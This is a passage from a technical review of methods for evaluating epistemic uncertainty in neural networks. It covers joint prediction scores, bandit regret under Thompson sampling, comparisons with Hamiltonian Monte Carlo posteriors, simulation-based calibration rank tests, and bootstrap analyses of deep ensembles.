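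Tuning on joint predictions also gave the weaker agents a better chance than usual, since researchers mostly tune such methods for accuracy or marginal loss. Deep ensembles and dropout still did not improve on the plain network. The comparison with the epinet was less even, because Osband and colleagues roughly adjusted the epinet's weight decay and prior scale to the training size and noise level but did not tune the older agents further.

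The plain network and the environments also shared an architecture, which probably made marginal predictions unusually easy. Osband and colleagues suggest this as one reason why their agents hardly differed in calibration, although published methods often differ on other datasets. Ensembles may help more when a single network fits the environment poorly. The tests with other widths and activation functions removed the exact match in architecture, and the differences in joint predictions remained. But Osband and colleagues don't say whether the ensemble's prior functions changed along with the environments. If they stayed the same, these tests also answer part of the objection about access to the generator.

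### A later use of the epinet

The Testbed results date from 2021 to 2023 and don't cover later methods. *E-PINNs* (Nair, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) adds an epinet to physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve differential equations. It compares the epinet with dropout and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, but its main measures are coverage, sharpness and calibration, not joint log-loss. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the predicted intervals, and sharpness is how narrow those intervals are.

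If an equation has one exact solution, its value at each point has no noise, so coverage can test whether the agent's intervals reflect its epistemic uncertainty at that point, but not whether its predictions account for an error at one point making a similar error likely nearby. Nair and colleagues set the prior scale to 1 for simplicity, but joint predictions in the Testbed were sensitive to that setting. Good coverage in their experiments therefore doesn't establish that the epinet's joint predictions are good.

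## Checking the score against decisions

Joint predictions are useful mainly because they can lead to better choices. If joint scores measure the right thing, agents with a lower joint loss should choose better, at least when a choice depends on several outcomes together.

### Two films for one customer

Wen and colleagues give the example of a service that recommends two of four films to a new customer and succeeds if the customer enjoys at least one. There are two equally common types of customer, and the service doesn't know which type this one is. The table gives the chance that the customer enjoys each film.

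| Customer | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.5 |
| Second type | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Unknown type | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

(The ones and zeros in the first two rows stand for 0.99995 and 0.00005.)

A service that goes by the bottom row recommends films 3 and 4. Given the type, the customer's reactions to the two films are independent, so the chance that a customer of either type dislikes both is 0.27 × 0.5, or about 13%. Films 1 and 2 each have a lower overall chance of being enjoyed, but every customer is almost certain to enjoy one of them.

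An agent that multiplies its marginal predictions still prefers the wrong films when it compares pairs. It expects the pair of films 1 and 2 to succeed 75% of the time and the pair of films 3 and 4 to succeed 85% of the time, but the correct figures are almost 100% and 87%. The service needs a joint prediction of order two, which is also the order at which Proposition 2.1 applies to this decision.

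### What an incremental learner has to keep

Unlike the film service, which chooses once, other agents predict a sequence of outcomes and learn from each. Theorem 4.1 of Wen and colleagues implies that such an agent may need to keep more than its current marginal predictions, even if nobody asks it for a joint prediction.

The theorem covers agents that learn incrementally, computing new parameters after each outcome from the old parameters and the new data pair, without going back to earlier data. Suppose that from some time on, such an agent's marginal predictions lose at most ε nats in total compared with the posterior agent's. Then its parameters at that time must contain all but at most ε nats of the information in the past data about the whole sequence of future outcomes.

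The coin with an unknown chance of heads shows why. After ten heads and ten tails, the posterior agent gives heads a probability of 50%, and one more head raises this to 52.2%. After 500 heads and 500 tails, the probability is also 50%, but one more head raises it only to 50.05%. An agent that stored only the 50% couldn't make both updates correctly.

The theorem concerns what the agent's parameters contain, not the joint predictions it gives. An agent can satisfy it by storing all its data and still produce joint predictions by multiplying its marginal ones. So a poor joint score doesn't prove that an agent will learn badly from new outcomes.

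### An arm worth trying

An agent's choice of actions affects what it will learn. Trying an action to gain information makes sense only if the result could change the agent's later predictions, and its joint predictions contain a forecast of such changes.

The simplest model of this problem is the *multi-armed bandit*. At each step, the agent chooses one of several actions, or arms, and sees only that arm's reward. Its *regret* is the expected reward it loses compared with always choosing the best arm.

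In the bandit that Wen and colleagues describe, the agent knows that every arm but the last gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The last arm either always gives 1 or always gives 0, with equal probability. Before any trials, the correct marginal prediction is 0.5 for every arm. But only the last arm is worth trying for information, because a single trial reveals whether it is the best or the worst. A joint prediction of order two is enough to identify this arm, as with the one-sided coin.

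One way to use such beliefs is *Thompson sampling*. The agent draws one environment at random from its beliefs and chooses the arm that would be best in that environment. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (DeepMind, 2023) points out that exact Thompson sampling has a constant regret in this bandit however many arms there are, while the regret of an agent that relies on marginal predictions grows in proportion to the number of arms.

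The table gives the expected regret for 1,000 arms and 10,000 steps. All the agents update their marginal predictions correctly after every reward.

| Joint predictions | How the agent chooses | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Tries the last arm first | 0.25 |
| Correct | Thompson sampling | 0.5 |
| Correct | Highest marginal prediction, ties broken at random | 250 |
| Correct | Highest marginal prediction, first arm wins ties | 2,500 |
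| Product of marginals | Thompson sampling, ties broken at random | 250 |
| Product of marginals | Thompson sampling, last arm wins ties | 0.25 |

When a Thompson sampling agent has correct beliefs, the last arm always pays in half of the environments it draws, so it soon tries that arm. An agent that multiplies its marginal predictions draws an environment in which every arm pays half of the time, so it has no reason to prefer any arm.

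The third and fourth rows show that an agent with perfect joint predictions can still act badly if its action rule is poor. An agent that always takes the arm with the highest marginal prediction ignores the rest of its beliefs. If ties are broken in favor of the first arm, the agent stays with that arm forever.

The agent in the last row does better than exact Thompson sampling only because its rule for ties happens to favour the right arm. Shuffling the arms before each run would remove this advantage and raise the agent's average regret to about 2,500. With shuffled arms, an agent that uses only marginal predictions can do no better than to try new arms one at a time, which gives an expected regret of 125. Good exploration in this bandit therefore requires more than marginal predictions, but joint predictions help only if the action rule uses them.

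### A bound on regret

Theorem 5.1 of Wen and colleagues connects prediction error to regret for a bandit with K arms that pay either 0 or 1. The arms' chances of paying can have any prior, including one in which the arms are related. The theorem covers a version of Thompson sampling that needs only simulated outcomes from the agent. Each step works as follows:

1. The agent simulates τ rounds, each with an outcome for every arm.
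2. The algorithm treats these outcomes as data and draws a chance of paying for each arm from the exact posterior given those data.
3. It chooses the arm with the highest chance, observes the reward and updates the agent.

Let ε be an upper limit, at every step, on the agent's KL-loss from the posterior agent for all τ rounds together. The regret after T steps is then at most

√( ½ × K × T × log K ) + ( K/√(2τ) + √(2ε) ) × T

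The first term is the known bound for exact Thompson sampling, which loses a lot of reward in a step only if it also learns a lot about which arm is best. It can learn at most log K nats, so large losses can't continue forever. The second term arises because τ simulated rounds don't fully determine the arms' chances. The third accounts for prediction error and comes from Pinsker's inequality, as in Proposition 2.1.

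The bound is loose. With 10 arms, 10,000 steps, an ε of 0.01 and a τ of 1,000, the first term is about 340 and the other two add about 3,650, for a total of roughly 3,990. Choosing arms at random loses only slightly more, about 4,090, if the ten chances are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

An ε of 0.01 is also hard to achieve, because the limit applies to all 10,000 outcomes in a thousand rounds with ten arms taken together. In the earlier example of a coin with a 0.6 or 0.4 chance of heads, the agent's mistaken odds about that single coin increased its loss by 0.059 nats on long sequences, nearly six times the limit.

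A larger τ shrinks the second term but tends to raise ε. The increase in ε is especially bad for ensembles, because their KL-loss can grow without limit as the sequence gets longer. The theorem therefore gives only a weak guarantee for the ensembles people use, though some of them explore well in practice.

Wen and colleagues say that good predictions over a number of rounds proportional to K are enough for efficient exploration. They set τ to K/ε, which leaves a possible loss of √(Kε/2) per step from the second term. To keep that loss small as K grows, ε has to shrink in proportion to 1/K, so τ has to grow with the square of K. Limiting this loss to 0.1 per step takes 5,000 rounds for 10 arms and 50 million rounds for 1,000 arms.

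The theorem thus supports the idea that accurate joint predictions lead to good exploration, but nobody can use it to turn a published score at order ten into a bound on regret. Its ε also applies to predictions from data the agent collected through its own choices, whereas the Testbed's training inputs are random.

### The neural bandit

For direct evidence, Osband and colleagues built bandit problems from the Testbed's random networks. The largest has 1,000 arms, each a random point in 50 dimensions. A random network at temperature 0.1 determines each arm's chance of giving a reward of 1. An agent starts without data and makes 50,000 choices, an average of 50 per arm.

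All the agents used Thompson sampling. At each step, the experimenters drew one model from the agent, such as one member of an ensemble, and took the arm with the highest predicted chance of a reward. The agent then updated on all the data so far. This is simpler than the algorithm in Theorem 5.1 because it uses the drawn model's predictions directly and requires no exact posterior. Wen and colleagues conjecture that a similar bound holds if the algorithm averages each arm's simulated outcomes, which for long simulations amounts to using the drawn model's predictions.

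Osband and colleagues tested six of the seven Testbed agents, leaving out Langevin sampling because it would have taken several orders of magnitude too much computation. They kept the settings that gave the best combined score on the Testbed, except that they weakened the regularization as data accumulated.

Every agent's choices improved over time, but regret differed greatly between agents. The comparison between regret and the Testbed scores used ten random seeds for both tests. Regret after 50,000 steps was highly correlated with the order-ten loss but had no significant correlation with the order-one loss. The same pattern appeared with 40 arms in two dimensions and 200 arms in ten dimensions. Since the Testbed scores came from two-dimensional inputs, a small prediction test that takes little compute apparently provides some information about decisions in a much larger space.

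The evidence is weaker than a high correlation suggests. Ten seeds for each of six agents give 60 points, but these are mostly repeated measurements of the same six methods. If the bootstrap treated all 60 as independent, the confidence interval is too narrow. Only two of the six, the hypermodel and the ensemble with prior functions, had order-ten losses clearly below the plain network's. Even if those two also had the two lowest regrets, a random ranking would produce that result one time in 15.

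Both of these agents also contain fixed random functions, so the correlation can't separate the effect of good joint predictions from any other effect of those functions. Testing Langevin sampling would have been especially informative, because it had the best order-ten score without any such functions. An easier way to separate the two explanations would be to vary the prior scale within one kind of ensemble and check whether regret rises and falls with the joint loss. Still, a causal link is plausible, because Thompson sampling depends on disagreement among an agent's models to explore.

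The lack of correlation between regret and marginal scores is weaker evidence than it seems, because the six agents' average order-one losses were almost identical and left little variation for regret to correlate with. Among agents whose marginal predictions differed widely, those with worse predictions would probably also make worse decisions.

The experiment also used only one rule for choosing actions, and that rule puts the plain network at a disadvantage. The network has only one model to draw, so its agent takes the arm that looks best. Some random exploration might lower its regret without changing its predictions. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that the action rule may confound the comparison.

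### What regret adds to a score

Regret depends on the whole cycle of predicting, choosing, observing and updating. An agent in a bandit learns from data that its own earlier choices produced, so an early mistake can persist, for example if the agent underrates a good arm and stops trying it. The Testbed's score doesn't include such effects because the Testbed trains an agent only once, on random inputs.

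Regret also weights errors by their consequences. If an arm is poor and the agent never chooses it, even a large error about that arm adds no regret. A joint score weights errors by how often the tester draws each input. With 1,000 arms, a serious error about the best one would hardly change an average score but could affect every choice.

This makes regret more relevant to someone who wants good decisions, but harder to interpret. High regret could come from the agent's predictions, its action rule or its updates. A joint score removes the action rule from the comparison, and the tester needs to train the agent only once per environment.

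### Exploration over many steps

In a bandit, choosing an arm doesn't affect which arms are available later. In reinforcement learning, an action can change the agent's state, so the agent may have to take several uninformative steps to reach a state where it can learn something.

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) includes a task called deep sea that requires this. The agent starts in the top left corner of a square grid with N rows. At each step it moves down one row and either left or right. Each move to the right gives a reward of −0.01/N, and each move to the left gives 0. An agent that moves right at every step receives an extra reward of 1 at the end. In each square, a fixed random assignment determines which of two actions moves the agent right, so the agent can't just repeat one action.

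The small penalties steer the agent away from the reward, and random actions find it with a probability of only 1 in 2^N per attempt. The benchmark allows 10,000 attempts, and N goes up to 50. Random actions succeed about ten times when N is 10, but have only about a 1% chance of succeeding even once when N is 20. An agent's score is the share of runs in which its average regret drops below 0.9 sooner than expected from random exploration.

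An agent that learns the values of actions can do much better if it draws one model at the start of an attempt and follows it to the end. If that model gives a high value to a distant square the agent has never visited, the agent will head there. Drawing a new model at every step could turn the agent around halfway. Osband and colleagues tested three standard methods, and only Bootstrapped DQN, an ensemble method that works this way, scored well.

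The benchmark deliberately measures only behaviour, so it does not score an agent's joint predictions. Success in deep sea is evidence that an agent explores systematically, but an agent can do so for reasons other than good uncertainty estimates. *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration* (2020) adds a bonus to the reward wherever the agent's value estimates are uncertain. Of the methods it compares, only the one with this bonus performed nearly optimally on both the standard task and a noisy version. Bootstrapped DQN did much worse with noise. Prior functions remained essential even when the bonus was large, so the bonus did not entirely replace good uncertainty estimates.

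The action rule also matters. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) compares three rules on deep sea. Thompson sampling draws one value estimate at random. K-learning raises the value of uncertain actions and favours actions with high adjusted values. Both used ensembles of 20 networks with prior functions, and both performed well on large grids. Soft Q-learning also favours actions with high estimated values but ignores uncertainty in those estimates, and it failed to explore. The paper describes the ensemble only for the two successful methods, so soft Q-learning's failure can't be attributed to the rule alone. The similar results of the other two suggest that an ensemble's uncertainty can be useful beyond Thompson sampling.

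*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* compares performance on these tasks with Testbed scores. Its agents estimate the value of each action in each state using networks that take a random index, such as the epinet. The agent draws one index per attempt and always takes the action with the highest value for that index. In the neural bandit, the epinet did better than large ensembles while using orders of magnitude less computation. Methods with better joint predictions on the Testbed also tended to do better in the bandits and on the Behaviour Suite tasks.

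This result extends the earlier correlation to environments with states, but the joint loss was still measured on the Testbed's classification problems. In the Behaviour Suite, the same methods estimate values by regression, with a different training loss. The comparison therefore shows that methods which do well on one test tend to do well on the other. It doesn't establish whether an agent's joint predictions about deep sea were accurate, or whether their accuracy explains its success there.

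### Recent tests by results

Later work often takes the link between joint predictions and decisions as established and reports only the decisions. In *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks*, Muhammad and Lahlou (2025) add an epinet to a generative flow network, which builds objects step by step and is trained to produce each one with a probability proportional to its reward. They argue that good exploration requires good joint predictions, but they measure how far the learned distribution is from the target and whether the network finds all the high-reward regions, without scoring the joint predictions themselves.

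In their experiments on a small grid, the network with an ordinary epinet came much closer to the target than the network without one. On a larger grid with a limited number of samples, it did about as poorly as the network without one. A variant that drew one of the epinet's fixed random networks, instead of combining them, found all four high-reward regions. Either better joint predictions or more varied behaviour could explain this improvement, and the reported measures can't distinguish the two.

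An agent that can't explore should instead use uncertainty to avoid actions whose value is poorly known. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) studies this problem in agents that learn from a fixed dataset. An existing method trains an ensemble and takes the lowest estimate for each action separately, which ignores how the estimates for different actions are related. Suppose an ensemble has two members, and one gives two actions the values 1 and 0 while the other gives them 0 and 1. Choosing between the actions with equal probability has an expected value of 0.5 under both members, but using the separate minimums gives 0.

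Chenreddy and Delage instead use an epinet to generate sets of plausible values for all actions together, which accounts for dependence between actions in the same state. They judge the method by the performance and robustness of the resulting behaviour, so they do not score the joint predictions either. Overstating uncertainty makes an agent too cautious when its data are fixed, as they are here, but can make it explore more when it collects its own, so the same error could hurt performance in one test and improve it in the other.

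*POETS* (Menet, Krause and Rahimi, 2026) applies Thompson sampling to the training of language models that search for proteins, molecules and quantum circuits. The ensemble members share most of one model's weights, so using 16 of them adds only 7.7% to the running time. The main measure in these searches is the best reward found so far. A bad attempt adds to regret but affects this measure only by using up a try, so a method can do well through a few lucky finds.

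They also check the uncertainty estimates directly. On molecular design tasks, the variance among the ensemble's reward estimates correlated almost perfectly with the squared error, which is useful evidence that disagreement within the ensemble indicates where it is likely to be wrong. But this check tests the uncertainty about one molecule at a time. An ensemble could pass it without representing that a mistake about one molecule makes a similar mistake about a related molecule more likely.

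## Comparing the agent's beliefs with a reference distribution

Joint scores and regret measure an agent's beliefs by their consequences. A more direct test is to draw many models from the agent and compare them with a reference. The reference can be the exact posterior, the true environments in a simulation, or the predictions of agents retrained on new data.

### Problems with a known posterior

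In a few problems, Bayes' rule gives the posterior as a formula. If a coin's chance of heads has a uniform prior between 0 and 1, the posterior after ten heads and ten tails is a beta distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.104. Linear regression with Gaussian noise and Gaussian processes also have exact posteriors, so Wang and colleagues could check a model's correlations against the true ones.

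The posterior gives the correct beliefs for each individual training set, so comparing the agent's beliefs with it on a single training set can be enough to expose an error, whereas doing so with the KL-loss from the true environment requires many environments.

The tester has to choose a measure of distance, and the choice can change the conclusion. The two-member ensemble from earlier splits its belief equally between 0.211 and 0.789, when the correct belief is uniform. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the correct belief and the ensemble's is infinite. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, is only 0.15.

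The same thing can happen with real approximations. *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* (2025) compares approximate posteriors with samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on small statistical models. One is the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution around its peak. In a factor analysis with 25 data points, a classifier distinguished the Laplace samples from the HMC samples every time, but the Wasserstein distance between the two sets was within two standard errors of the best result. An approximation can produce this result if it is in roughly the right place but has the wrong shape.

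For neural networks, comparing predictions makes more sense than comparing weights. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function, so two agents can have very different weights but identical beliefs about the environment.

### Long sampling runs on neural networks

The posterior over a neural network's weights has no closed form, but Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) can approximate it. HMC simulates a particle moving over the posterior density in weight space and records its position at intervals. Each small step requires a gradient over the whole training set. Given enough time, the recorded positions are draws from the exact posterior.

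Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used 512 Google TPUs to run HMC on a 20-layer image classifier, with 40,960 CIFAR-10 images as training data. They left out data augmentation and replaced batch normalization because both make the likelihood of the training data unclear.

They ran three chains from different starting points, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and each step required a full pass through the training data. Approximating the posterior for a single training set therefore took about 61 million passes.

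Nobody can prove that such a run has converged, but separate chains should at least give similar results. A standard statistic for comparing chains is close to 1 when they agree. It was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, but very large for some of the weights. *Flexible Variational Bayes based on a Copula of a Mixture* (2021) cites similar convergence failures as a reason not to compare distributions over a network's weights with those from HMC. The samples are therefore a more credible reference for predictions than for weights.

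Izmailov and colleagues used two measures to compare HMC with methods that need less computation. *Agreement* is the share of test images for which HMC and the other method assign the highest probability to the same class. *Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over images. The last column of the table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, which contains corrupted versions of the test images.

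| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| Langevin sampling with momentum and a cyclical learning rate | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% |
| Langevin sampling | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
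| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |

The agreement and total variation in the first row compare one HMC chain with the other two. They show roughly how close a method could come to this reference, since even separate runs of HMC don't match perfectly.

The deep ensemble was much closer to HMC than a single network was, and closer than mean-field variational inference was, the family of methods that includes Bayes by Backprop. According to the paper's text, the ensemble also beat Langevin sampling on total variation, but in the published figures Langevin sampling did slightly better.

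This seems to contradict the Testbed, where deep ensembles scored no better than plain networks. But agreement and total variation compare predictions for one image at a time, so they test only marginal predictions. The training set was also large, and in the Testbed prior functions mattered most when data were scarce.

A tester could also use HMC samples as a reference for joint predictions by treating each sample like a model drawn from a Testbed agent. The averages would be noisy for long sequences because there are only 720 samples and they are not fully independent.

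The last column shows that HMC was less accurate on corrupted images than every alternative in the table, so moving closer to the reference could make an agent worse. The posterior gives the best predictions on average if environments come from the prior, but real photographs don't come from a normal distribution over network weights. A comparison with HMC therefore tests how well an agent carries out Bayesian inference for a given prior and network, but it can't show that either is suitable.

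Izmailov and colleagues found that the choice of prior made little difference. On a set of film reviews, three kinds of prior gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9%. But this result again concerns marginal predictions, and in the Testbed the epinet's joint predictions were sensitive to the scale of its prior.

### A competition with the same kind of reference

*Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022) describes a NeurIPS 2021 competition to match HMC predictions. The competition attracted hundreds of submissions. According to the organizers' page, *neurips bdl competition* (2021), the smaller track used CIFAR-10, and the larger one added medical images and regression problems. Entrants had to use the organizers' network for each dataset, since a different network would have a different posterior.

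*Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024), which presents a later version of the winning method, lists the top three entries, which agreed with HMC on 78.7%, 77.8% and 77.3% of CIFAR-10 test images. These figures are not comparable with the 91.5% for deep ensembles above, because the competition used a different network. To judge whether 78.7% is good, one would need to know how often separate HMC chains agree on that network.

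All the winning entries combined several separate regions of weight space, whereas a standard variational method covers only one. This is evidence that covering several regions helps an agent match the posterior's marginal predictions. The rules in *Getting Started* required a table of class probabilities with one row per test image, so the classification tasks could not measure the quality of an entry's joint predictions.

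### Ranking the truth among the agent's draws

In a simulation, the tester knows the true environment and can check an agent's beliefs without computing a posterior. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe the following procedure for a single unknown number, such as a coin's chance of heads:

1. Draw a true value from the prior.
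2. Generate training data from it.
3. Train the agent on the data and draw L values from its beliefs.
4. Count how many of the L draws are below the true value. This count is the true value's rank.

The tester repeats these steps N times and plots a histogram of the ranks. If the agent's beliefs match the posterior, every rank from 0 to L is equally likely, because the true value is also a random draw from the posterior, given the data. With nine draws from the agent, for example, there are ten values from the same distribution, and each has a 10% chance of being the smallest.

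The shape of the histogram helps diagnose errors. If the agent is overconfident, the true value often falls outside the range of its draws, and the ranks pile up at both ends. If the agent is too uncertain, the ranks pile up in the middle. If its draws are consistently too high or too low, the histogram slopes.

In the earlier example, the ensemble with prior functions but no noisy labels had a variance of 0.008 after ten observations of an unknown number, while the posterior variance was 0.091. The difference is easy to see, because the true value would fall in the middle half of such an ensemble's draws only 16% of the time.

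Talts and colleagues used L = 100 and mostly N = 10,000 in their tests. The procedure showed that an automatic variational method was badly wrong about the slope in a simple linear regression. It can also indicate an error where there is none, because successive draws from a Markov chain such as HMC are correlated, which produces spikes at the ends of the histogram even if the chain samples the right distribution. Talts and colleagues avoid this by keeping only draws that are far enough apart in the chain.

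For neural networks, training takes most of the computation, because every repetition needs a newly trained agent. Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 repetitions per histogram bar, so a ten-bar histogram takes about 200 training runs. That is nearly as many as the Testbed uses for all 21 of its combinations of temperature and training size.

Checking whether an agent recovers one true value would take less work, but misleading data could make a correct posterior look wrong, as in the earlier test on a single coin. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out that Bayesian inference is usually calibrated only on average over the prior.

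This check tests whether the method produces models distributed like draws from the posterior, so unlike KL-loss, it doesn't penalize an ensemble for being small. If an ensemble's three members are independent draws from the exact posterior, the true value is equally likely to have any of the four possible ranks, and the ensemble passes. Its KL-loss can still be large, because KL-loss measures the predictions of the finite ensemble, and three models approximate the whole posterior poorly.

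### An agent that ignores its data

An agent can pass the rank test without learning anything. Suppose it ignores its training data and always draws from the prior. The true value also comes from the prior, so it is equally likely to have any rank among the agent's draws. The histogram is flat, just as it is for the posterior agent.

KL-loss easily distinguishes an agent that ignores its training flips from the posterior agent. On coins with a uniform prior, the posterior agent's KL-loss from the true environment at order ten falls from 0.85 nats before training to 0.29 after ten flips, while the other agent's stays at 0.85.

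*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) shows that the tester can fix this weakness of the rank test by ranking a quantity that depends on both the data and the unknown value. The paper recommends the likelihood, the probability that a given value assigns to the training data. Many researchers had thought the weakness was inherent in the test.

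A single coin flip shows why this works. If the coin lands heads, the likelihood of each possible chance of heads is that chance itself. Coins that land heads tend to have a high chance of heads, so the true chance is higher than a random draw from the prior with probability 2/3. By symmetry, the same holds for the chance of tails if the coin lands tails. If an agent ignores the flip, its draws therefore tend to have too low a likelihood, and the true value ranks too high on average.

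Modrák and colleagues tested the idea on a problem with two unknown numbers and a known posterior. With the likelihood, it took a handful of repetitions to detect an agent that ignored all its data, and about 20 repetitions to detect an agent that ignored only one of three data points. When the agent ignored one of 20 data points, the likelihood of the whole dataset showed little sign of the problem even after 1,000 repetitions, but the likelihood of the ignored point revealed it fairly quickly.

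They also prove that any error in the posterior will make some quantity of this kind fail the test. Their proof uses the ratio of the correct posterior density to the agent's, which the tester usually can't compute. In practice, a flat histogram shows only that the agent passed for the quantities the tester chose.

The likelihood would also be useful for testing neural networks. If every member of an ensemble has overfitted, each will give the training labels a higher probability than the true environment does, so the true environment will always rank lowest.

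### Ranking a difference between two inputs

The tester can also use ranks to check whether an agent treats its ignorance about two inputs as related. The tester takes the difference between the environment's values at the two inputs and ranks it among the differences that the agent's models predict for those inputs. Both values in each predicted difference have to come from the same model, for the same reason that one model has to predict a whole test sequence.

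In an example from Modrák and colleagues, two unknown numbers, which we can treat as an environment's values at two inputs, have a posterior correlation of 0.8. One agent has the right mean and variance for each number but treats the numbers as independent. It passes when the tester ranks either number alone but fails when the tester ranks their sum, difference or product. The likelihood is the first quantity to show a serious problem.

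The table gives the standard deviations after three observations and how often the true value falls in the middle half of the agent's draws. For a correct agent, the true value would fall there 50% of the time.

| Quantity | Correct standard deviation | Agent's standard deviation | Truth in the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either number | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Difference | 0.32 | 0.71 | 87% |
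| Sum | 0.95 | 0.71 | 38% |

The agent is too uncertain about the difference between the two numbers and too confident about their sum because it doesn't recognize that they tend to be high or low together. A joint score would also penalize this agent, but it is a single number, whereas the histograms show which relationship the agent has missed.

For a network, the tester can draw new pairs of inputs in each repetition. Like test sequences in the Testbed, pairs from the same environment are not independent.

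### Retraining in one environment

The third kind of reference doesn't require a prior. The tester keeps one environment fixed, draws many training sets from it, trains the agent on each, and measures how much the predictions vary. This tests reliability by showing how different a prediction might have been if the data had come out differently.

Retraining varies the training data while holding the environment fixed, so the resulting spread is not a posterior. A posterior describes which environments could have produced a fixed set of training data.

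The spread of an estimate across training sets can be very different from the spread of the posterior. Suppose a coin always lands heads, and each training set has ten flips. Every training set then has an observed heads frequency of 1, so the spread across training sets is zero. But with a uniform prior, the posterior after ten heads has a mean of 11/12 and a standard deviation of 0.077. This remaining uncertainty is justified, because among coins drawn from that prior that land heads ten times in a row, one in 12 will land tails on the next flip.

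The posterior agent also predicts 11/12 after each of these training sets, so its predictions have no spread either. A tester who used retraining as the standard would wrongly conclude that the posterior agent overstates its uncertainty.

The two measures are usually closer for coins with a less extreme bias. With ten flips of a fair coin, the frequency of heads has a standard deviation of 0.158 across training sets, and the posterior after five heads and five tails has a standard deviation of 0.139. With 1,000 flips, both are about 0.016.

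### Testing evidential networks

Researchers have used such a reference to test *evidential* networks, which output a distribution over the class probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves, so a single network can estimate epistemic uncertainty for each input. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) reports that Jürgens and colleagues (2024) compared evidential methods with bootstrapped estimates of a model's parameters, which they used as a standard for the uncertainty due to random training data.

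A coin shows what this kind of comparison can reveal. Suppose the network outputs a distribution with mean m and variance v for the chance of heads, and the training loss is the squared error averaged over this distribution. For an outcome y, coded as 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the loss is

(y − m)² + v

This is lowest when v is zero, however few flips there are. A designer can add a penalty for narrow distributions to stop the variance from collapsing. But if the penalty has the same weight for every flip, the average loss is the same after five heads in ten flips as after 500 heads in 1,000, so the best output, including its variance, is also the same.

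Both the posterior and the retraining spread shrink by a factor of roughly ten between these two cases, so either reference would reveal the failure. The network's stated uncertainty depends on the weight of the penalty, not on the amount of data. Reducing the penalty for larger datasets wouldn't fix this when coins have different numbers of flips, because a coin with ten flips and a coin with 1,000 would still get the same variance if both landed heads half the time.

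This argument covers only losses of that form, so it doesn't rule out every evidential method. A separate distribution for each input also doesn't specify how the probabilities at two inputs vary together, so even if every spread were correct, the distributions would not determine the network's joint predictions at different inputs.

### What deep ensembles capture

With a real dataset, the tester usually can't draw new training sets. Jain and Bates instead bootstrap one dataset and estimate epistemic uncertainty by applying the usual entropy decomposition to the predictions of models trained on the resamples. They prove that as the dataset grows, the ratio of this estimate to the mutual information between the model's parameters and a new outcome approaches 1.

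For two classes, their formula says that this mutual information is approximately

variance of the estimated probability / (2 × p × (1 − p))

where p is the true probability. For a coin, the variance after n flips is p(1 − p)/n, so the mutual information is about 1/(2n). After ten heads and ten tails this gives 0.025 nats, and the exact value for a uniform prior is 0.022.

The result assumes, among other things, that the model can represent the true environment, that only one setting of its parameters does so, and that every true probability is strictly between 0 and 1. The coin that always lands heads violates the last condition. Reweighting ten heads still gives a frequency of 1, so the bootstrap estimate is zero, while the mutual information under a uniform prior is 0.035 nats.

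Jain and Bates split their estimate into a part from reweighting the data and a part from randomness in training, such as the starting weights. For CIFAR-10, they trained ten networks on the full dataset and ten on each of ten reweighted copies. On average, the data part was 0.21 times as large as the training part. On three other datasets, including medical images and news articles, the ratio was between 0.42 and 0.55.

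The members of a deep ensemble differ only in training randomness, and the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were 0.83 to 0.94 times the size of the training part. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work well because they capture most of an estimate that is correct for large datasets.

The measurements support the first half of this claim better than the second. The theorem applies to models that fit their data optimally. If only one setting of the parameters is optimal, the training part is zero, as in the earlier linear-regression ensemble. The theorem therefore covers only the smaller part of what they measured. They acknowledge that some of its assumptions are doubtful for neural networks, and their experiments don't compare the total with an exact posterior.

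It is also doubtful whether the training part measures ignorance of the environment. Averaging the predictions of many networks removes the effect of random starts without adding any data. Still, networks that fit the same data can disagree because the data don't settle which is right. The Testbed results suggest that random starts alone don't produce enough of this disagreement when data are scarce.

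### Errors that retrained agents share

Even a perfect measure of spread leaves out errors that every retrained agent makes. For a fixed environment, the average squared error of a predicted probability is the variance of the predictions plus the square of their *bias*. Bias is the difference between the average prediction and the true probability. The fair-flip agent's predictions have no variance, but on a coin with a 90% chance of heads they are always wrong by 0.4. In the example of the coin that always lands heads, the posterior agent is always wrong by 0.083, close to its posterior standard deviation of 0.077.

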